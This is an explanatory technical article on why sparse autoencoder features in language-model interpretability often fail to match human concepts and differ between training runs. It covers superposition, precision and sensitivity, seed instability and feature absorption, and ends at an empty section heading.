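# Why learned interpretability features fail to generalise and do not always match human concepts

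## What a learned feature is, and what matching a concept would require

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Since 2023, one of its main tools has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to split a larger network's internal activity into thousands or millions of parts. Each part is a *feature*, a learned unit with a direction in the larger network's activity and a rule for when it switches on. Researchers then interpret features as *concepts*, meaning ideas as people understand them, such as "coffee" or "deception". If a feature matches the concept, researchers could use it to watch a model for signs of deception, or turn it up or down to change the model's behaviour. Often the two do not match, and understanding why requires knowing how features are learned.

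### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and passes the result to the next layer. We can picture this list as a point in a space with one dimension for each entry. A *neuron* is, roughly, one entry in the list. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record every neuron in a network, silence or stimulate it, and try any input they like.

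Researchers cannot easily say what a neuron means, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older vision model, Inception v1, has a neuron that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called *polysemantic*, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) counts them among the main obstacles to a concise account of what a network computes.

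The usual explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*: a network stores more meaningful directions than its activation space has dimensions. An activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries would then be a weighted sum

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

of underlying directions $f_j$, with $m$ much larger than $n$ and nearly all the weights $a_j$ equal to zero on any given token. Only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular in $n$ dimensions, but a space of high dimension has room for a great many that are almost perpendicular. As long as few of them are in use at once, their small overlaps do little harm. A neuron is just one axis of the space, so it picks up something from every direction that leans its way, and its behaviour looks like a jumble.

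Superposition remains a hypothesis, and a neuron can come to respond to several different things without it. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common situations A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model can assign all its probability to the correct token there, but must split it evenly among three tokens in the other situations, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires in both. This was one reason the team stopped trying to build language models whose neurons each respond to one thing, and instead decomposed the activations of ordinary models after training.

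### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into $m$ numbers, one per feature, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i$$

Here $W_{enc}$, $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ are learned weights and biases. The activation of feature $i$ is $z_i$, and its direction is $d_i$, a column of the decoder's weight matrix. A feature *fires* on a token when $z_i$ is above zero. The set of features is the *dictionary*, and $m$ is its *width*. So a feature has two separate parts, an encoder row that determines when it fires and a decoder direction that determines what it contributes.

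Training adjusts both to minimise

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\,\right]$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, called an "L1" penalty because it adds up the sizes of the activations, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each $z_i$ in the penalty by the length of $d_i$. Without that factor, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

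SAE designs differ mainly in σ, the rule that determines which features fire. With ReLU and an L1 penalty, a feature fires whenever its encoder value is above zero, and the penalty keeps most values at or below zero. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, so one token can have more features firing than another. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold and zeroes any value below it.

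A toy case shows the whole path. Let the activation space have two dimensions and the dictionary three features, with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (-0.8, -0.6)$. Let the encoder use these same directions as its weights, with a bias of −0.5 for every feature, and set the decoder bias to zero. Now feed in $x = (3, 1)$:

| Feature | Encoder value | After ReLU | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|
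| 1 | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 2.5 | yes |
| 2 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| 3 | −2.4 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −3.5 | 0 | no |

The reconstruction is 2.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (2.5, 0.5). It differs from $x$ by 0.5 in each dimension, so the squared error is 0.5. The activations sum to 3, so with $\lambda$ = 0.1 the loss is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

Suppose that feature 2 is the "coffee" feature. Under TopK with $k$ = 1, it would be silent on this input because feature 1 has the larger value. A heavier L1 penalty has a similar effect. If feature 2 goes silent and feature 1 stays at 2.5, the squared error rises from 0.5 to 1.25 while the sum of activations falls from 3 to 2.5, so silence gives the lower loss for any $\lambda$ above 1.5. In both cases the feature is silent even though the text still mentions coffee. The loss has no term for coffee or any other concept. It rewards accurate reconstruction from sparse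 activations, and the hope is that the features this produces match human concepts.

Templeton and colleagues say that their objective is only a proxy for interpretability, and that they do not know how to tell whether they have balanced error and sparsity well. Artificial data, where the right answer is known, shows how unreliable the proxy can be. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four SAE designs with matching width and sparsity. When some directions were far more common than others, as one expects in real text, all four designs reached an explained variance of about 71% (the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces). Yet TopK recovered only 43% of the true directions, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU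 and Matryoshka (a nested design) recovered 7–9%, almost all of them the most frequent. TopK recovered 99.9% when every direction was equally common, so the task was possible in principle. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than random directions, but a good reconstruction score does not guarantee that the dictionary contains the right directions.

### What Anthropic claimed

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the team looked most closely at one with 4,096. Their central claim was that features are much easier to interpret than neurons. To test it, one team member scored features and neurons without knowing which was which, using examples from the full range of activation strengths. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons.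 The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, and a 0 meant that the scorer could not form a guess.

Templeton and colleagues then trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features fired per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. The paper went further than earlier ones and reported that many features respond to the same concept across languages, in both text and images, and in both concrete instances and abstract discussion. One feature, for example, fires on code with a security hole and on prose about security holes. The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. It fires strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek.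 It also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge.

These are striking results, and both teams hedged them. Bricken and colleagues chose their showcase features because they were easy to analyse, and warned that some mixing of meanings may hide at low activations. Templeton and colleagues likewise picked features with straightforward interpretations for their detailed tests, and found that even these become less specific as they fire more weakly. They also did not think they had found anywhere near all the features. Claude could list every London borough when asked, but the 34-million-feature dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. (A missing feature need not mean missing information, since the model may combine several broader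 features to pick out one place.)

### What a match would require

A label such as "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" can be wrong, so checking it requires a criterion for when part of a model represents a concept. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) uses a two-part criterion, quoted from Freiesleben, as its working hypothesis. Under this criterion, part of a model represents a concept if it activates when instances of the concept appear in the input, and if manipulating it changes the functional role of the concept in the model's prediction. In Freiesleben's example, the part that represents addition is active every time the network adds, and without it the network can no longer solve common addition problems that it could solve before.

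A unit that fires on every token would satisfy the requirement to fire whenever the concept is present, so a matching feature must also stay inactive when the concept is absent. Altering the feature must also change the concept's role in the output, which is independent of the other two requirements. An SAE is trained only on activations, with no information about what the model goes on to write, which is why Bricken and colleagues could treat a feature's effect on output as a separate check on their interpretation.

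Firing and silence come with two different error rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of inputs containing the concept on which the feature fires. *Precision*, which the Anthropic papers call specificity, is the share of the feature's firings in which the concept is present. Imagine 1,000 texts, 100 of them about coffee, and a supposed coffee feature:

| | Feature fires | Feature stays silent |
|---|---|---|
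| Coffee present | 27 | 73 |
| Coffee absent | 3 | 897 |

Precision is 27 out of 30, or 90%, and sensitivity is 27 out of 100, or 27%. The feature classifies 924 of the 1,000 texts correctly, because most texts are not about coffee and it does not fire on most texts. Someone who used it to find texts about coffee would still miss nearly three quarters of them. A feature can also fail in the opposite way. If it fires on 400 texts, including all 100 about coffee, it has perfect sensitivity but a precision of 25%.

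Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly, all of which come from the left-hand column. The 73 misses have an activation of exactly zero, the same as the 897 texts that have nothing to do with coffee, so ranking texts by activation cannot distinguish them. Bricken and colleagues also looked at weaker activations, because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single concept if one inspects only their top examples. This helps with assessing precision, but it cannot reveal misses. Finding those requires using some independent means to collect texts that contain the concept, then checking where the feature does not fire.

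Bricken and colleagues could do this for a feature that fires on Arabic script, because the characters show which tokens belong. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, and 98% at high activations, which is good precision for something so rare. But in a random sample of texts, the feature failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the". Another Arabic-script feature fired in exactly those places, so the dictionary as a whole still contained the information. That is good enough for reconstruction, but anyone watching only the main feature would have missed one of the most common elements of written Arabic.

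Most concepts have no such marker. In 2023 the Anthropic team aimed to establish both sensitivity and specificity for each showcase feature. By 2024 its list of aims included only specificity and influence on behaviour, and Templeton and colleagues explain that they had trouble measuring sensitivity rigorously at scale. It is hard to generate text about a concept without bias, and they describe the Wikipedia sentences about the Golden Gate Bridge as a "basic check".

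The researchers also note that a feature may stand for something narrower than its label suggests, in which case its failure to fire is not an error. One of their own features fires on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. As a typo feature, it has poor sensitivity and poor precision. It does much better as a feature for errors in code, though the researchers suspect that many other features cover other kinds of error, and they do not claim that this one catches them all.

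## Why training again gives different features

An SAE's weights start as random numbers determined by a *seed*, a number that the researcher picks arbitrarily. Many of the features one SAE learns are missing from a second SAE trained on the same activations with a different seed, although one would expect the second to learn any feature that corresponds to something in the language model. The SAE's loss has many separate low points, and the starting weights influence which of them training reaches. The number of missing features depends partly on how one compares the two dictionaries.

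### Comparing two dictionaries

The features of an SAE have no natural order. Shuffling them, encoder rows and decoder directions together, changes nothing in what the SAE computes, so the tenth feature of one dictionary need not correspond to the tenth of another. A comparison must first pair the features up. Most studies do this with the cosine similarity of decoder directions,

$$\cos(d, d') = \frac{d\cdot d'}{\|d\|\,\|d'\|},$$

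which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

One-to-one matching gives each feature of dictionary $D$ its own partner in dictionary $D'$, using the pairing $\pi$ with the highest average similarity:

$$S(D, D') = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos\!\big(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

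The standard Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility. Maximum cosine similarity is a simpler method that matches each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, with score $s_i = \max_j \cos(d_i, d'_j)$, and lets several features share a neighbour. If the first dictionary has two near-copies of a coffee feature and the second has only one, maximum cosine finds a good partner for both copies, while one-to-one matching gives one of them a poor partner. In practice the choice matters little. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used one-to-one matching and found that most features had the same partner under either method. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used maximum cosine and also found that the two methods match almost the same set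 of features.

Counting the features that come back also requires a cut-off. Both papers use a cosine of 0.7, which is an angle of about 46 degrees. Directions at that angle are far closer than chance but far from identical. Paulo and Belrose match encoder rows and decoder directions separately, and call a feature *shared* only if both matchings give it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions.

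With many seeds, one can estimate how often each individual feature returns. Gerasimov and colleagues take one SAE as the anchor, train $N$ others, and compute a reappearance probability for each feature $i$ of the anchor:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\!\big(d_i^{(0)},\, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

The bracket is 1 if run $k$ contains a match and 0 otherwise. A feature is *stable* if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 and *unstable* if it is at most 0.05. With 95 other runs, a stable feature has a match in at least 91 and an unstable one in at most 4.

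### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth feedforward block of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. (A feedforward block is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.) Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random seed differed. The matched pairs fell into two groups, one of highly similar features and one of largely unrelated features. Only 42% of features met the definition of shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the figure was 30%.

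They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine. About 35% of the features in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. If that trend holds beyond nine SAEs, each new one will have some features that no other has.

Some of these orphans look interpretable. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its label has a detection score of 0.865, meaning that a judge who saw only the label could usually tell which texts activate the feature. Its assigned partner in the other SAE has a similarity of 0.10 and fires on characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for its contrast, and orphans score lower on average, but the example shows that a single run can miss a feature that people would find meaningful.

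The overlap between seeds also depends on the SAE's settings. In the Pythia experiments, it fell with larger dictionaries and higher $k$, the number of active features, but increased with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. This may be why earlier work on GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and L1 training, found that more than 90% of features were shared.

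Gerasimov and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Each SAE had 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token, and was trained on the residual stream at layer 7. The residual stream is the running total to which every block of the model adds its output. The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75, with 52% of features stable and 10% unstable. The other 38% fit neither category and must reappear in roughly six runs out of ten on average. Another table in the paper gives 45% stable and 8% unstable for the same layer and width, so these shares are approximate. As training tokens increased from 10 million to 10 billion, the unstable share dropped early and then levelled off at about 8%.

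The Pythia and GPT-2 papers differ a good deal in their results. In the Pythia paper, 42% of features have a partner in one other run. This figure should be compared with the GPT-2 paper's mean reappearance probability of 75%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen feature has a match in one other run. The GPT-2 paper's 52% measures something different. Likewise, the 35% of features found in only one of nine runs in the Pythia paper corresponds to the 10% that are unstable in the GPT-2 paper.

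The two studies used different models, sites within the model, matching rules, widths and training texts. The model is probably not the main cause of the difference in their results. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the residual stream of a version of Pythia 160M, 57% of the features were stable, meaning they came back in nearly every run, compared with 42% that came back in a single run when Paulo and Belrose used the feedforward block. The site and the stricter matching rule are the most likely explanations, though neither study varied them one at a time.

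Studies of the same layer of the same model can find very different levels of feature stability. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia 70M and found that 64% of features had a match in both of two other runs. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained TopK SAEs on the same layer, and fewer than 10% of features in their ordinary SAEs had a partner with a cosine above 0.7. Their dictionary was twice as wide. The matching rule cannot explain such a large gap, since both figures use decoder directions and the same cut-off. Training length may explain part of it. Among the features that Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion.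 The value of $k$ also matters. With 256 active features, only 3.4% of the dictionary was stable, and most of the rest never fired. A figure such as "30% shared" or "64% stable" therefore applies to one training recipe, not to SAEs in general.

### What the unstable features contribute

Unstable features in GPT-2 fire less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, and they respond more often to parts of words and less often to phrases. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model label each feature, and kept the labels that scored above 0.7 in detection. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable labels and 32% of the stable ones. A typical unstable feature fires on words that begin with "Tor" or contain "cran", and a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and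 similar expressions of purpose. The labels differ enough that GPT-5, after seeing 100 labelled examples, could sort other features into the two groups from their labels alone with 88% accuracy.

To find out how much each group matters, the researchers removed random sets of either $N$ stable features or $4N$ unstable ones, using more unstable features to make up for their lower activity. They then measured how well the remaining features reconstructed the activations, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when it used that reconstruction. Removing stable features did much more harm than removing the larger number of unstable ones, which changed both measures only slightly.

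This is good evidence that the unstable features contribute little to overall performance, but weaker evidence that they are unimportant on the tokens where they fire. A feature active on one token in 550 can matter a great deal on that token and barely change an average over all tokens. The test does not examine such cases separately, although they matter to anyone looking for a rare behaviour.

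### One space, many bases

A feature can fail to come back even though the information it carried is still there. Suppose that the activations lie in three dimensions, that one SAE learns the three axes as its features, and that another learns the rows of $B$:

$$I = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&2\\2&2&-1\\-1&2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Both sets are *orthonormal bases*, meaning that the vectors in each set have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so every point in the space is an exact weighted sum of either set. The cosine between a row of $I$ and a row of $B$ is one of the entries of $B$, and the largest entry is 2/3, or about 0.67. A researcher who counts features as shared only if their cosine reaches 0.7 would report 0% overlap, although the two dictionaries span the same space. A researcher who instead averages the similarity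 after one-to-one matching would report 0.67 for the same two dictionaries.

This example illustrates only the counting. Training would often favour one of the two bases, because the loss rewards sparsity. The point (3, 0, 0) needs one active feature in the first dictionary. In the second, it needs weights of 2, 2 and −1, and an SAE's feature activations cannot be negative. Real SAEs can end up with different bases only in parts of the space where no single sparse description of the model's activations is clearly better than the others.

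Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial case to test whether this can happen in training. They used 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, of which eighty were generic in the full space and twenty lay in a single plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight of the 100 directions. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly, and those features reappeared in nearly every run. Features for the twenty directions in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true directions poorly. Yet the subspace they spanned was more similar across seeds than expected by chance, so the SAEs found roughly the right region but learned different features within it.

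The test shows that crowding many directions into a small subspace is enough to make features unstable, but the researchers do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. Turning the features within the plane may not fully explain even the artificial result. With a cut-off of 46 degrees, four directions spread evenly around the plane would match every direction in it. But the reappearance probability was 0.25, which suggests that the learned features also contained parts from outside the plane, or that the SAEs placed few features in the plane.

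In GPT-2, the pattern is similar but much less extreme. The directions of unstable features effectively occupy about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions (59–65%), compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable ones. Comparing runs gives stronger evidence that whatever makes features unstable happens in much the same part of the activation space each time. The main directions of one SAE's unstable subspace account for another SAE's unstable features almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions do. A simple classifier that learned to recognise unstable features from their directions in one run also worked nearly as well on the next.

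### No unique list, or a stable core

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activation space, but that we should not treat its dictionary as a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses. *PhysSAE* (2026) takes a similar view of networks that solve physics equations, interpreting a mean cosine of about 0.35 between SAE seeds as a sign of different but equally valid decompositions. Gerasimov and colleagues instead emphasise that most of what matters for reconstruction and prediction is in features that recur across training runs, and that the rest is ambiguous within a region that also recurs.

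In a subspace with many directions close together, a feature in the stable core might be matched to one that is merely nearby. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing when matched features fire. The correlation between a stable feature's activations and those of its match was typically 0.90, while for the second-best match it was at most 0.03. Agreement was highest in the most crowded parts of the dictionary, and features there were also more likely to be stable. The team had expected the opposite, since a crowded region seems to leave more room for different choices of basis. Most stable features therefore seem to be the same detector learned twice. Testing whether they also play the same part in the model's computation would require interventions on the model.

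There is also a mathematical argument that agreement is possible. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a theorem about sparse dictionaries to TopK SAEs. Two SAEs must learn the same features, apart from their order and scale, if exactly $k$ features fire on each input, the reconstruction is perfect, and no two different combinations of $k$ features give the same activation. The activations must also cover enough combinations. The theorem guarantees uniqueness for a suitable set of

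$$n = k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

examples, where $m$ is the width. For 16 features with 3 active, that is 940,800. For 16,384 features with 64 active, the number has more than 300 digits. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the theorem only says what suffices, but real SAEs also fall short of perfect reconstruction. And directions packed into a plane violate the requirement about combinations, because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. The theorem therefore says little about the very features that turn out to be unstable.

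Song and colleagues mainly argue that consistency between runs should be a standard test, so that researchers who label thousands of features do not have to start again after every training run. They respond to the objection that exploratory work does not need stable features by saying that claims about causes or safety do. They also dispute that instability is inevitable, reporting a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M. This score is the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching (ignoring sign), so it is not comparable with a share of features above 0.7. The team also chose each design's settings to maximise the score. Mean similarity ranged from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most frequent.

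On balance, the evidence supports a stable core of features, but only for a particular model, site and training recipe. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each trained their SAEs on the same data in the same order, which probably makes matches easier to find. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs trained on two different collections of text, and the similarity scores fell by around 0.1 to 0.2. The core also changes with the size of the dictionary, for reasons the next section explains. The share of stable features collapses in SAEs trained on a network with random weights, so the core does depend on the model having learned something.

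Training runs can agree with each other and still be wrong. Wang and colleagues trained ordinary TopK SAEs on artificial data with known directions. The dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.57 to each other but only 0.48 to the true directions, so different seeds can evidently produce some of the same mistakes. A feature that disappears in the next run is a poor candidate for a unit of the model, but recurrence alone does not show that a feature is one.

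### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to use a different type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 features:

| Design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
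| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

L1 training almost eliminates unstable features, but it leaves 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK at similar sparsity. JumpReLU seems to offer a better trade-off. With 93 active features, it explains as much variance as TopK does with 80, and it has a third as many unstable features.

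Song and colleagues rank TopK above L1 training, but both seed studies found the reverse. Song and colleagues' score averages over the whole dictionary, and their L1 SAEs had many features that rarely fired and hardly ever matched. They also tuned each design for consistency, whereas Paulo and Belrose compared designs at the same sparsity. These differences may explain the disagreement, but nobody has shown that they do.

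Other remedies change the training objective. Jedryszek and Crook penalised large weights, which raised the share of active features that met the strict definition of shared from under 2% to about 35%. The penalty also left only about 1,700 of the dictionary's 16,384 features active. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not check this by training a small one without the penalty. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports higher similarity between seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Gerasimov and colleagues gave more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little, which reduced instability but made reconstruction substantially worse.

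In an ordinary SAE, a decoder direction can lie anywhere in the space. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Averaging over every activation would take too much computation, so the method groups the activations into 32,000 clusters and averages the cluster centres, with a small correction learned during training. On the vision model DINOv2, this raised the average similarity between runs with different seeds from 0.54 to 0.93, while explained variance fell only from 89.5% to 89.3%.

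That seems to have almost no downside, but the features also became much more alike. The highest cosine similarity between two features in the same dictionary rose from 0.73 to 0.97, and the stable rank, a rough count of the dimensions that dominate the dictionary, fell from 142 to 6. Fel and colleagues regard this as useful structure, but some of the agreement between runs may come from the features already resembling one another. Their published pseudocode also initialises the dictionary with the cluster centres, so runs that use the same centres start from the same directions. All their experiments are on vision models. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text, they could not get competitive reconstruction.

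Wang and colleagues instead put the features in a fixed order. Their SAE must rebuild the activations from the first feature alone, then from the first two, and so on, with a loss that averages over these prefixes:

$$L = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\;\mathbb{E}\,\Big\| x - \sum_{i \le \ell} z_i\, d_i \Big\|^2$$

Here $p(\ell)$ is the weight given to the first $\ell$ features. Early features have to be useful by themselves, so the most common ones tend to come first. The paper proves that this recovers the true features in order of frequency if the data are exactly sparse and have only one sparse description. But under those conditions, the best solution to ordinary training would contain the same features in a different order, and matching already corrects for order. The proof does not cover the case where several bases fit equally well.

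On artificial data, ordering the features raised the similarity between SAEs trained with different seeds from 0.57 to 0.66. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 features, the ordered SAEs were more consistent than Matryoshka SAEs across the first 1,024 features, but this advantage was gone by the first 2,048, and they were less consistent across the whole dictionary. They also needed more computation and reconstructed the activations slightly less well.

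Another approach is to leave training unchanged and predict which features are likely to be stable. Lim and colleagues do this with six measurements of a single SAE, such as how strongly a feature fires and how close its nearest neighbours are. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their classifier ranks the stable one higher 87% of the time. Closeness to neighbours alone achieves 82%, and firing frequency alone, which Song and colleagues had linked to consistency, achieves only 61%. Training the classifier requires several SAEs, but it then works on larger Pythia models almost as well as a classifier trained directly on those models. On GPT-2, it achieves 77% after the measurements are rescaled.

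Gerasimov and colleagues build a new dictionary from features that reappear when training is repeated. They pool the features of several SAEs, remove near-duplicates, keep the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probability, and train the new dictionary briefly on about 2 million tokens. Explained variance returns almost to its original level, and the average detection score of the labels rises from 0.82 to 0.85. But the new dictionary does slightly worse on two benchmarks that test how cleanly features separate one concept from another.

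Selecting features by reappearance requires training several SAEs to obtain one, although a modest number is enough. During the final training, some of the selected features drift towards directions with a lower reappearance probability, which suggests that less stable directions do help with reconstruction. The selection also removes, by design, any feature that only one run has found, which would include the feature for country names in Supreme Court citations.

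## How sparsity leaves holes in general features

A feature can reappear in every training run and still miss cases it should cover. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B has a feature that fires on most words beginning with S but not on "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found many such gaps and named the cause *absorption*, in which a general feature stops firing on certain cases because a more specific feature covers them. Better optimisation would not remove these gaps, because they lower the loss that training minimises.

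### Why the broken feature costs less

Suppose a model has two perpendicular directions of length 1, $u$ for "starts with S" and $v$ for the word "short". Suppose also that the general direction $u$, the parent, is active on 25% of tokens, and the specific direction $v$, the child, is active on 5%. Because "short" starts with S, $v$ is only active when $u$ is. The activation vector is then $u$ on 20% of tokens, $u+v$ on 5%, and zero on the rest.

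A faithful dictionary has one feature for each of the directions $u$ and $v$. On "short", the parent and child features both fire with an activation of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. If a merged feature that points along $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ replaces the child feature, it can rebuild $u+v$ exactly with an activation of √2. The parent feature then doesn't need to fire, and the penalty falls to about 1.41.

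| Token | Share | Faithful: parent, child | Cost | Absorbed: parent, merged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 20% | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Neither | 75% | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every token perfectly, but the average sparsity penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.27. The absorbed dictionary therefore has the lower loss for any positive penalty weight λ. Its parent feature fires on 20 of every 25 tokens that contain the concept, so sensitivity drops to 80% while precision stays at 100%.

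A small change to the encoder is enough to produce this hole. If the parent feature's encoder row is $u-v$, its value is 1 on $u$ and $(u-v)\cdot(u+v)=0$ on $u+v$, but its decoder direction is still exactly $u$. Most seed studies match features by their decoder directions, so the broken feature would still count as a perfect match.

TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but their limit on the number of active features also favours absorption. With $k$ = 1, the faithful dictionary can fire only one of its two features on "short", which leaves a squared error of 1, while the absorbed dictionary leaves no error.

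Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version for L1 training. They let the degree of absorption δ run from 0 to 1, with $u-\delta v$ as the parent's encoder row and $v+\delta u$ as the child's decoder direction. Reconstruction is perfect at every δ, and the average cost is

$$q_{both}\,(2-\delta) + q_{parent}$$

where $q_{both}$ is the share of tokens with both directions and $q_{parent}$ the share with only the parent. The cost falls steadily as δ rises, provided that the child ever occurs. At full absorption it is 1 on the child's tokens, lower than the 1.41 above, because the merged direction in the proof has length √2 and the penalty ignores length. If the penalty is weighted by length, as in Anthropic's later SAEs, the cost on those tokens is $(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which also falls all the way, from 2 to 1.41. The proof compares dictionaries within one family, so whether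 training really moves in this direction is an empirical matter.

### Absorption in artificial data

Chanin and colleagues built a toy model with four perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions, the first active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. They trained an SAE with four features on 100 million of these activations. When the directions were active independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then let the second direction occur only together with the first, still on 5% of inputs. The first feature did not activate when the second direction was present, and the second feature's decoder direction became a mixture of the first and second directions. The SAE still recovered the other two directions perfectly.

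Less tidy data produced *partial absorption*, in which the parent feature fires only weakly. When the parent direction varied a little in strength, the parent feature typically fired at 0.22 on inputs containing the child, compared with 1.00 elsewhere, and did not fire if the parent was weaker than usual. Partial absorption also occurred when the child did not always imply the parent. In a version where 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the parent feature fired at only 0.67 when both were present. Counting a feature as "on" only above some threshold would record many of these weak activations as misses.

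Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 directions and allowed an average of two active features per input. Based on the experiment's probabilities, an average of 2.14 directions are active per input, slightly over the limit. Keeping the parent off whenever the child is active lowers the average to 1.90, which is within the limit.

### The word "short"

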